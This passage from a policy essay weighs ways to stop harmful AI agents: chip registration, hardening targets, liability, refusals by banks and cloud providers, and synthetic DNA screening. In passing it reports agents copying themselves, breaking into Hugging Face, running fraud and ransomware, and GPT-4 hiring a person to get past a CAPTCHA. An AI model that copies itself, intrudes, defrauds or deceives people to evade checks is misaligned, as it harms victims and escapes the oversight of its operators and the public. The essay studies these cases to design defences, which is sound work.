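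The registration rule is aimed directly at self-replication, but it would work only on chips that have the processor. Gomes acknowledges that older chips will stay in use for years and argues that their share will fall as new ones replace them. That answer is reasonable for frontier training, which needs thousands of recent chips, but weaker for small agents. Palisade's most successful open-weight model ran on one A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. The model has 27 billion parameters, so it would probably fall below the registration threshold anyway. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which draws on test results for more than 5,000 open models, describes models becoming more capable at smaller sizes, so old hardware will be able to run better agents over time.

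Gomes also concedes that the scheme needs the cooperation of a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, and that early versions may have to give up some security to allow more sophisticated rules. Because a government could use the same controls to watch researchers or cut off political opponents, Gomes would require approval from several parties for any shutdown, a public record of each one, and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them. These safeguards would also slow the response to a fast-spreading agent.

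Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities, and Barnett and colleagues would restrict only the release of high-risk models. The two sides may therefore agree about the most dangerous models. They disagree about the many less dangerous ones, including models good enough to run a fraud or break into a poorly defended server, and about whether governments should restrict releases before building an alternative to those releases.

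## The case for protecting targets and keeping access open

Some researchers expect capable models to become widely available even if controls on weights or chips delay their spread. They would put more effort into protecting hospitals, banks, power grids and other likely targets, and into making those responsible for harm pay for it. Others add that people should have a right to use agents, and that a few large companies should not decide who may run one.

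In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research group that will work partly on this kind of protection, and called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) had already observed that many approaches to AI risk tried to restrict harmful capabilities, and recommended building society's ability to adapt as well.

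Narayanan and Kapoor set out the argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, including by making harm less likely after a shock such as the release of a powerful open-weight model. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The attacker may use a model to read social media profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model that writes the email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters, browsers that warn about fake websites, and staff training, all of which also work against human attackers.

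Some of these defences still depend on intermediaries. For example, email companies usually run the filters that check messages for signs of an attack, but these filters don't check whether the sender has permission to run an agent.

### Limiting transfers or excluding agents

A bank that wants to reduce theft by agents could let every customer send up to $2,000 a day to recipients they have never paid before. The bank would hold anything above that for a day, during which the customer could cancel it. If a thief took over an account holding $40,000 and the customer noticed within a day, the thief would get $2,000. The bank wouldn't need to know whether the thief was a person or an agent.

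The second bank tries to detect and block agents. Suppose it receives 100,000 logins, 1,000 from agents and 99,000 from people. Ten of the agent logins and 30 of the human logins are attempted thefts. The bank's software flags 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people. The bank then blocks 900 agent logins and 990 human logins, and stops about 9 of the 40 thefts. Nearly 900 of the blocked logins come from agents doing harmless tasks for customers, such as paying a bill.

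The first bank's limit on transfers has drawbacks too. An honest customer may have to wait a day to buy a car, and a thief who controls 500 accounts could still take $1 million. Excluding agents would be easier to justify if agents committed most of the thefts, or if they carried credentials so that the bank didn't have to guess which customers were agents. A bank could use both methods, but the limit still works when the software fails to recognise an agent.

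In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends similar limits for businesses. For example, a cap on orders per hour would limit the damage if a supplier's agent mistakenly ordered thousands of parts instead of one. Jackson also advises people to keep some money in an account their agent can't reach, and infrastructure operators to preserve manual or older ways of working, even though these cost money to maintain.

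Most of these measures work without attribution, which is a considerable advantage with open-weight models. The cap on orders works equally well against a misused agent, an ownerless one, and a lawful one that has made a mistake.

Jackson expects accidents involving AI to become routine, because operators are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected. A country that handles accidents well could gain more from AI than one that adopts it first. In Jackson's illustration, the country that comes second in developing advanced AI has accident costs only 5 percent lower than the winner's, and eventually overtakes it. The advantage is large when costs almost cancel the benefits. If AI brings $100 billion a year in benefits and causes $98 billion in damage, cutting the damage by 5 percent raises the net gain from $2 billion to $6.9 billion. If the damage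 were only $10 billion, the same percentage cut would raise the net gain from $90 billion to $90.5 billion.

Jackson also wants infrastructure operators to be able to recognise agents' traffic and block it when it threatens a service, and does not present resilience as a replacement for prevention. Such blocking is a form of chokepoint enforcement, but operators would use it in emergencies and otherwise admit agents.

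### Punishing harmful acts

Limits on transfers reduce what a thief can take, but they don't punish the thief. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They were responding to incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where the operator was a company that could be found and could pay damages. For a self-hosted agent, the nearest equivalent is to hold the operator liable, which deters only operators who think investigators could find them. If an agent has no owner, a court might still hold the person who released it responsible.

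Some American lawmaking has moved from restricting information to punishing its harmful use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through such instructions.

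Kapoor and Narayanan do support some checks on customers. They want synthetic DNA makers to screen orders more carefully, and they want better tracking of access to dangerous materials. These are chokepoints too, but they are specific to one kind of harm. A cloud company's customers use the same machines for almost everything, so the company has much less information for deciding whom to refuse.

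### A right to use an agent

Platforms already refuse agents for commercial reasons. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, points out that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, an AI search firm, from using Slack data. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for agents and would benefit from easier access.

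Boulos argues that people need agents because companies already use AI on them. An airline can adjust its fares to get as much as possible from each passenger. In response, a passenger's agent could compare many airlines and dates. If each airline can refuse the agent, the passenger loses that help.

Boulos argues that existing law offers little protection. Antitrust law deals with monopolies, but refusing outside software is common across the industry. Discrimination law protects particular groups, but these platforms refuse everyone's agents. Boulos therefore proposes that people have a right to access their own data and the systems they depend on, whatever tool they use. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would establish part of this right. It would require large platforms to provide interfaces that let a person's chosen agent examine the data the platforms hold about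 that person and potentially have it removed.

Such a right would conflict with a default-deny rule if credentials were expensive or if a platform could withhold them from competitors. The right belongs to a person who wants to use a service, so it would not necessarily protect an anonymous agent. A platform could still ask whom the agent represents and apply the same request limit to every tool.

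The harder problem is that an attacker can take over a loyal agent and misuse its access. Lawmakers first drafted the ACCESS Act after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without authorisation, so they had seen the harm that carelessly giving outsiders access could do. A right of access would need an exception for security, and platforms would have an incentive to interpret it broadly.

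### Lawful customers who lost service

Boulos also complains that card processors decide in practice what people can sell online. Three episodes since 2010 illustrate how this happens.

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting its site within days, and in December PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. All of these companies acted without a court order. In January 2011, the US Treasury said it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. That October, WikiLeaks suspended publication to raise money, saying the payment blockade had cut off 95 percent of its revenue. It won a partial remedy in April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began, when Iceland's Supreme Court upheld an order for the payment company Valitor to process its donations again.

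In 2013, the US Department of Justice started Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants. The operation caught some wrongdoing. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed in January 2014 to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by online lenders. But in 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk businesses that included lawful trades such as firearms and tobacco sales alongside Ponzi schemes. Gun dealers and payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts.

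The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014. Its inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played little part in the operation, but that the list had led some bankers to believe the FDIC disapproved of those customers. The Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation was over.

A bank may drop a customer even if regulators haven't ordered it to. Suppose an account earns the bank $500 a year and an investigation would cost it $100,000. Once the yearly chance of an investigation exceeds 0.5 percent, the bank loses money on the account on average, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. A cloud company that faced fines for serving a harmful agent, but no penalty for refusing a harmless one, would make the same calculation.

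In the most recent episode, in July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving online stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for computer games, removed many sexual games and banned content that broke the rules of its payment processors or card networks. Itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search, including free ones, while it reviewed them. It began restoring the free games about a week later.

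Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. A developer whose game had disappeared could not easily tell which company had made the decision, so it was unclear whom to appeal to.

All these cases involve known organisations or businesses, and unlicensed agents would be harder to find. The cases support Denton's claim that a few payment companies can put real pressure on a target. They also suggest that lawful customers will lose service unless the rules give companies a reason to keep them.

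### Who would control the checks

Mandatory checks could also strengthen the largest intermediaries. Suppose a system for checking agents costs $5 million a year to run. A cloud company with 100 million customers would pay five cents per customer, while a rival with 100,000 customers would pay $50. Small companies could buy the checks from a specialist, but then many of them would depend on that specialist's decisions.

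Some of the companies that would run these checks also compete with their customers. Amazon rents out computers and also runs an online shop, where it already blocks outside AI tools. If the law required Amazon to block unsafe agents, a competitor would find it hard to prove that Amazon had blocked its agent for another reason. Firms that carry and filter traffic for many websites could gain similar power by choosing which credentials to accept. The credentials also weaken privacy, because they can link a person's activity across many services.

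In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on who may build or publish powerful models to leave fewer companies in the market, so that many products would depend on the same model and share its flaws. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A shared system for checking agents could have the same weakness, since anyone who learned to forge its credentials could deceive every company that relied on it.

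Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote that limiting access to models "is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". The chokepoint they mean is access to the models. Downstream enforcement would have several chokepoints, because banks or cloud companies could each refuse an agent, and an agent that gets past one might still fail at another. Brittleness is therefore a weaker objection to downstream enforcement than market power is.

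Kapoor and Narayanan's essay also lists three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. Identity checks on every cloud customer would show the first two signs, but not the third if a legislature passed them after ordinary debate.

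### Safeguards and the time hardening takes

Supporters of enforcement can reply that the abuses came from vague duties and informal pressure, which better laws could prevent. A law could list the evidence that justifies a refusal and require the company to give its reasons. An independent body could hear appeals within days, and companies could owe compensation for mistakes. In August 2025, President Trump ordered American bank regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance, partly in response to complaints about Operation Choke Point. The order restrains regulators but gives a game developer no right against a card network, so appeal rights would have to bind the companies as well.

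These safeguards are harder to provide when agents copy themselves quickly. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, so a company might have to suspend an account first and hear the appeal afterwards. The appeal could provide some evidence, because a lawful operator will usually answer a notice, while an ownerless agent may have nobody to do so. Whether anyone replies would be a poor test on its own, since a small business can miss an email and a fraudster can invent a convincing explanation.

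Hardening targets also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and these often have little money or expertise. The federal government would have to pass laws, fund the work and coordinate many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call its record on this "underwhelming". Jackson adds that a company may hesitate to pay for protection if an attack can still reach it through a less careful supplier.

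The main historical evidence for hardening comes from software. Programs that search for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download many of them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so they could find flaws first and fix them. The same argument supports keeping models available, since Hugging Face's defenders needed open-weight models after the July break-in. But after a software company fixes its product, a hospital still has to install the fix on machines it may not be able to switch off. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, and that teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

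Kapoor and Narayanan have also become less confident about how much time defenders have. In their September 2026 essay, they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and call for urgent action in case attackers gain the advantage. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think they are still too optimistic, and replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overturn such expectations. If the forecasters are right, hospitals may still be installing basic protections when much more dangerous agents appear.

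Narayanan and Kapoor accept that publishing models openly could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend continuing cautiously and being ready to change course, though changing course can't affect open weights that have already been released.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters of the three positions value freedom and safety differently, but they also disagree about facts that evidence could help to settle:

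- **How much serious harm requires a regulated service?** If most of it requires payments or rented computers, intermediaries can prevent a good deal. Agents that run on stolen machines strengthen the case for acting on weights and chips, or for protecting the machines.
- **Can companies recognise harmful agents without refusing many lawful ones?** The answer depends on whether credentials are hard to forge and whether investigators can trace an agent to its operator.
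- **Where do operators go after a refusal, and how much worse are the alternatives?**
- **Does reducing the number of harmful agents reduce the harm in proportion?** The answer may differ between ordinary fraud and a catastrophe.
- **Can the weakest targets improve faster than open-weight models?** If they can't, supporters of resilience need some way to buy time, and would have to choose between restricting models and asking intermediaries to restrict the people who use them.

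## Which harmful activities must pass through regulated services

Refusing a service stops a harmful activity only if the activity can't continue without it. One way to find out is to break the activity into the steps it needs and ask four questions about each step:

1. Does the step need a service that someone else provides?
2. Does the law require the provider to verify its customers, or to look for this kind of misuse and act on it?
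3. Can the provider recognise the harm from what it sees?
4. Does the operator have a substitute, such as another provider, a stolen machine or a different method?

Blocking a single step is enough to stop an activity if the activity needs that step and nothing can replace it, as with the purchase of the camera lens.

The third question rules out providers that can't tell harmful use from ordinary use. Every agent needs electricity, and governments regulate electricity companies closely, but a power company can't tell a fraudster's computer from a neighbour's. The answer to the fourth question often depends on whether the provider serves the operator or the victim. An operator can choose its own email company, cloud host and country, but not the victim's bank.

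An activity must use a regulated service if at least one necessary step depends on a regulated service that has no practical substitute. It usually uses one if substitutes exist but are scarcer, slower or more expensive. It does not have to use one if the operator can complete every step without it. The table applies this test to ten activities, each at the step where refusing service would do most to stop the activity.

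| Activity | Most exposed step | Provider and its legal duties | Can it recognise the harm? | Substitutes | Regulated service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Delivering the messages | Victims' email companies; few duties to verify senders | Often, from patterns across many messages | Text messages, social networks | Need not |
| Payment fraud | Moving the victim's money | Banks and card companies; must verify customers and report suspicions | Sometimes, though a deceived customer's payment can look normal | Few, if the money starts in a bank | Must |
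| Ransomware | Turning the ransom into ordinary money | Digital-currency exchanges; must verify customers in many countries | Sometimes, after a victim reports the payment | Exchanges under weaker rules | Usually |
| Network intrusion | Reaching the target | Internet and cloud companies; few duties to look for intruders | Rarely, from traffic alone | Machines the agent has already broken into | Need not |
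| Covert influence campaigns | Running accounts that reach an audience | Social networks; duties vary by country | Sometimes, when accounts act together | Smaller networks, the operator's own websites | Usually |
| Harassment and defamation | Opening an account | Platforms and email companies; some must remove illegal posts | Threats often, false claims seldom | Many other free services | Need not |
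| Hiring people for tasks | Paying them | Payment companies; must verify customers | Rarely, since the wage looks like any other | Digital currency, or unpaid help | Usually |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Placing the order | DNA manufacturers; duties depend on the country and the buyer | Often, from the order and the customer | Few | Usually |
| An agent renting its own computing power | Opening and paying for an account | Cloud companies, with few identity duties; payment companies, with strict ones | Rarely, since most computing looks alike | Stolen or privately owned machines | Usually |
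| Generating illegal images or malicious code offline | None | None | No | Not needed | Need not |

These are judgements about typical cases, and a change in the law could alter several of them. Phishing, for instance, already passes through a few large email companies, which filter out much of it, mainly because their users want them to.

In a ransomware attack, an attacker locks a victim's files and demands payment. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an operation called JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by a language model. An agent can lock a hospital's records just by breaking into its systems, but its operator needs a way to spend the ransom. Regulated services would discourage operators who want profit by refusing to convert ransoms into ordinary money. That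 refusal would not stop a saboteur or recover records that are already locked.

Influence campaigns depend on platforms to reach an audience. Happe and colleagues cite an operation, reported by Anthropic in 2025, that used about 100 fake social media accounts. The operator could have published the same material on a private website without anyone's permission, but few people would have seen it. The company that runs a large social network can also see when a hundred accounts are behaving alike.

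### Fraud and the victim's bank

Suppose an agent poses as a supplier and persuades a furniture company to pay a $40,000 invoice into a new bank account. The agent first has to learn who supplies the company and who pays its bills. It can find much of this on public websites, whose owners see only ordinary visits. It then writes the email on its operator's own machine, without using any outside service. The email must pass through the furniture company's email provider, which may filter it but has no general duty to establish who sent it.

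The payment is the first step that a regulated company has to carry out. A clerk at the defrauded business tells its bank to send $40,000. Both that bank and the receiving bank must follow know-your-customer rules, but neither sees the false invoice. The first sees an authorised customer paying a new recipient, and the second sees a large sum arriving. Either may still notice something unusual and hold the money while someone calls the supplier.

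The last step is spending the money. A human fraudster wants cash or goods, but an agent working for itself might want only computing power, which it could buy from a host that accepts digital currency. Denton expected agents to need regulated exchanges to convert such currency, but an agent that spends it directly doesn't need one. The agent would still have to get the furniture company's dollars out of the bank. If the victim already holds digital currency, the agent can avoid the bank too, so fraud usually, but not always, has to pass through regulated services.

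Victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, including about $2.8 billion from business email compromise, the type of fraud in this example. Much of that money passed through banks that had verified their customers. A regulated service can therefore miss a lot of fraud even when the fraud has to pass through it, because the third question, whether the provider can recognise the harm, remains hard.

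### Harassment and work done offline

An operator who tells an agent to accuse a teacher of theft across the internet needs only one outside service, a platform where the agent can publish the accusations. The agent can write them on the operator's machine, and many platforms give an account to anyone with an email address. Nobody pays for anything, so no bank is involved.

The platform can read the accusation and still not know whether the teacher stole anything, though it can recognise a threat more easily. If it closes the account, the agent can open another free one, there or elsewhere. Preventing this would require almost every service that accepts public posts to check users' identities, including those of people with good reasons to write anonymously.

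Existing law mostly applies after publication. Since May 2026, for example, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify who opens an account.

Offline generation gives intermediaries even fewer opportunities to intervene. If someone makes an illegal image with a self-hosted model, an intermediary has no chance to act until that person shares or sells it.

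For malicious code, that delay may matter little, since code does no harm until it runs. Once an agent uses it against a target, the activity becomes an intrusion, and the target's own defences apply. For sexual images of children, making and possessing the material are already crimes in many countries, so waiting until someone shares it means missing part of the offence. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count includes only videos that its analysts or the public came across, so it omits any that never left their maker's computer.

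Governments have also tried to control hacking tools themselves. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list. According to Happe and colleagues, security researchers and companies objected that the rule would make it harder for them to share information about flaws across borders, the United States declined to implement it as written, and members later narrowed it. Even a well-drafted export rule would not let officials see a program that an agent writes on a home computer.

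### Cheaper labour and the same services

Agents can do the reading, writing and programming in all of these activities at low cost. Happe and colleagues reviewed reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly used models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and drafting phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Agents also let less skilled people attempt this work. But an operator still needs a bank account, an audience or a DNA manufacturer, depending on the activity.

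Suppose each successful fraud takes 20 hours of correspondence at $5 an hour and a $50 account to receive the money, for a total of $150. If an agent handles the correspondence for $1, the total falls to $51, and the account makes up 98 percent of it. Doubling the price of accounts would have raised the old total by a third, but it almost doubles the new one. This strengthens the case for acting on accounts, the regulated step in the fraud.

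The fraudster can also afford to pay more for an account. If each victim yields $400, the fraud used to break even when an account cost $300. With the agent, it breaks even at $399. Enforcement therefore has more influence over the fraudster's costs, but must raise them further to make the fraud unprofitable.

Harassment has no such step, so if $1 of computing replaces 20 hours of writing abuse, the total cost falls by 99 percent. Agents will therefore probably make the activities in the "need not" rows cheaper by a larger proportion than the others, and regulated companies can do the least to stop those activities.

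Agents that work cheaply can also make harmful activity harder to recognise. An email filter that looks for thousands of copies of the same message is less effective when an agent writes each one separately. Providers can use the same technology to check their customers at lower cost, and some of the clearest figures on that cost come from sellers of synthetic DNA.

### Synthetic DNA as a physical chokepoint

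Companies that make synthetic DNA receive a genetic sequence as a file and send the customer the physical molecule. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but it could also help someone build a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to catch dangerous orders. The company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

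*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best point for interrupting the making of a biological weapon. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects on screening. They and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points, from pipettes to safety cabinets.

Their reasons correspond closely to the questions in the dependency test. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. An order for DNA also reveals far more about its purpose than an order for a pipette, because the sequence can match a dangerous organism. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it, about 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

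Physical work also makes biology slower to automate than hacking. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory with the minimal cost of starting to attack with a language model. An agent could place an order by itself, but someone has to receive the parcel and work with its contents. Contract researchers and remotely operated "cloud laboratories" could do that work for a customer they never meet, and the IFP paper names both as further chokepoints to secure.

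The law was the weakest part of this chokepoint in 2026. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade. A DNA provider calls voluntary screening "largely an honor system" in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy for research that the federal government funds. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists what those suppliers must do:

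- send the orders that the policy covers to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers' identities;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep the records for at least eight years.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened. It also requires a benchtop machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Full force comes in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules could then lose federal funding for up to five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

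The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen every customer, but those with no federally funded customers have little reason to accept the cost. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the requirement to the whole American market, but neither had become law by mid-November. The bills have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

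*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's report on the new American rules, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but pointed to other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only within the United States and excludes machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding.

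*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain's screening guidance as voluntary, while a bill in New Zealand would make screening a legal duty. The proposed European Biotech Act would require screening across the EU, but ministers were still debating the act in June (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026). American rules may also spread through trade. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to American buyers. According to IFP, at least one German company adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

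#### How much of the market screens

Zakaria and colleagues report that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide, or under 10 percent. Some of the others may screen without saying so publicly. A count of companies also gives a small workshop the same weight as a multinational, but Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) write in *Competitive Compliance* that the voluntary consortium represents most gene synthesis capacity.

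Neither figure shows how well the screening works. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers posed as a nonexistent organisation. Most of the providers they approached, including most of the consortium members, shipped material that should have raised concern. Other specialists disputed the test's method. The IFP authors have seen the results of several unpublished tests and say these support the general conclusion that current screening is inadequate.

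They want more than 80 percent of providers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. A simplified version of their reasoning shows why coverage matters. Suppose 80 percent of providers screen, those providers catch 90 percent of dangerous orders, and a buyer can't tell which providers screen. The buyer's first order then has a 28 percent chance of succeeding. If half of the buyers who are refused give up or are arrested, and the rest try again under the same conditions, about 44 percent of buyers eventually succeed. If only 20 percent of providers screened, about 90 percent of buyers would eventually succeed.

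Reporting a suspicious order to the police matters as much as refusing it, because if refusals had no consequences, every sufficiently persistent buyer would eventually succeed at either level of coverage. The calculation also assumes that buyers are uncertain about which companies screen. The IFP paper warns against publishing lists that remove this uncertainty, yet the American policy requires a public list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where they can buy. A law that covered every seller in a country would reduce this conflict.

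The cost to lawful customers seems modest. Comparing sequences is cheap, and most of the expense comes from checking customers. A study cited by IFP found that AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. One analysis estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, though any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a pandemic attack.

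### When an agent recruits a person

A common objection to all of these checks is that an agent can find a person to pass them. The usual example is from 2023, when GPT-4 used a Taskrabbit worker to get past a CAPTCHA. The worker didn't know what the help was for, so the threat of punishment would not have deterred them. How serious this problem is depends on what the check is meant to establish.

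Any human helper can pass a CAPTCHA, because it tests only whether a person is present. A helper can also pass an identity check, but the account is then in the helper's name. Investigators can question the helper, who may remember who made the request and how the money arrived. That doesn't identify the operator, but it gives investigators a starting point that an anonymous account wouldn't.

A third type of check covers whether the customer has a good reason for the purchase. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation, has developed forms for this purpose for synthetic DNA. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* explains that one form establishes who a new customer is and whether the order involves other parties. A second, for sequences of concern, collects evidence that the customer and the intended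 use are legitimate. A stranger hired for an afternoon would struggle to provide that evidence, but a real scientist whom an agent had deceived could do so more easily. The test with the fictitious organisation also suggests that many sellers have not checked legitimacy carefully enough.

Relying on human helpers also limits how far an agent can expand. Software can copy itself, but every new helper has to be found and persuaded. Suppose a bank allows one account per person and an operator wants 10,000 accounts. At $50 per helper, that costs $500,000, and any of the helpers might become suspicious or talk to the bank. The payments usually have to go through a regulated company, and the operator may have to recruit through a job platform, which can notice the same odd task appearing repeatedly. If the agent deceives people into helping for free, the operator doesn't have to pay them, but each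 account still requires a different person.

The objection is therefore weakest for activities that need thousands of accounts, such as large-scale fraud, and strongest where one success is enough, such as a single dangerous DNA order or one rented server from which an agent can begin to spread. There, a provider can't rely on the cost of recruiting helpers to deter misuse, and has to ask customers whether they are acting for someone else. An unwitting helper has no reason to lie, and the question may be their first sign that something is wrong.

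## Cloud providers and the renting of computing power

A cloud company can stop an agent's computation by switching off the machine the agent runs on. But it can act only against customers it has reason to suspect, and it knows much more about who pays for a machine than about what the machine is doing.

### What a provider can see

A cloud company usually has a customer's name, email address, phone number and payment card, though it may have checked little beyond whether the card works. It also records the hours of use, the load on each chip, and how much data goes where.

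Cloud providers also learn of misuse from complaints. If an agent attacks a hospital's server, the hospital's security staff can look up which provider controls the IP address the attack came from and tell it when the attack happened. The provider can then match the address and time to an account. When a customer rents only one machine, the provider's first sign of trouble may be a complaint made after the attack.

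A cloud provider does not normally see the model, the operator's instructions or the text the model produces. It could often copy data from its own hardware, but contracts and privacy law limit when it may do so, and banks and hospitals would not rent from a company that read their files. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

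*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a provider could probably tell from billing records and basic hardware measurements, without reading customers' data, whether a customer was training a large model or running one at scale, and roughly how many calculations the job took. A provider could easily close an account, but could not block a particular model, such as one that spreads like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data.

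Those conclusions apply to large jobs. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, which few other jobs do. An agent running on one GPU works in bursts and sends out small amounts of text, as does a translation service or a student's chatbot.

### Four roles for cloud companies

Governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks have similar duties. Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies in the same way. A provider would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify customers' identities and their claims about large jobs, and cut off those who broke the rules.

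The scheme was designed for frontier AI. To spare individuals and small firms, it would examine only customers who use enough computing power to develop or deploy the most advanced models. This limit is sensible for overseeing a few large developers, but it exempts nearly everyone who runs an agent on a rented GPU.

Heim and colleagues also warned that developers could avoid the rules by splitting their work among several providers or moving it abroad, so providers would need common reporting standards and governments would need to cooperate. Splitting the work is even easier with agents, because a hundred agents can run on a hundred unconnected machines, while the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

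The legal basis for the scheme has since weakened. The scheme built on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. It also relied on customer checks in a proposed rule that had not taken effect by spring 2026.

### American rules on cloud customers

The Department of Commerce published that proposal in January 2024. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account. They would have collected the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the network addresses used to reach the account. They would have kept these records for at least two years after the account closed. Each company's procedures would also have had to state when it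 would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not establish who the customer was.

These checks would have applied to a foreigner renting even one small server, including on a free trial. If the customer and all the owners behind the account were American, the provider would only have had to confirm that. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with cyberattacks, and Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that ignoring obvious signs of such training would not have excused a provider. Running a finished model would not have triggered a report.

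The identity checks could still return. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), they derive from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, while the reports on training came from an order by Biden. The 2021 order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

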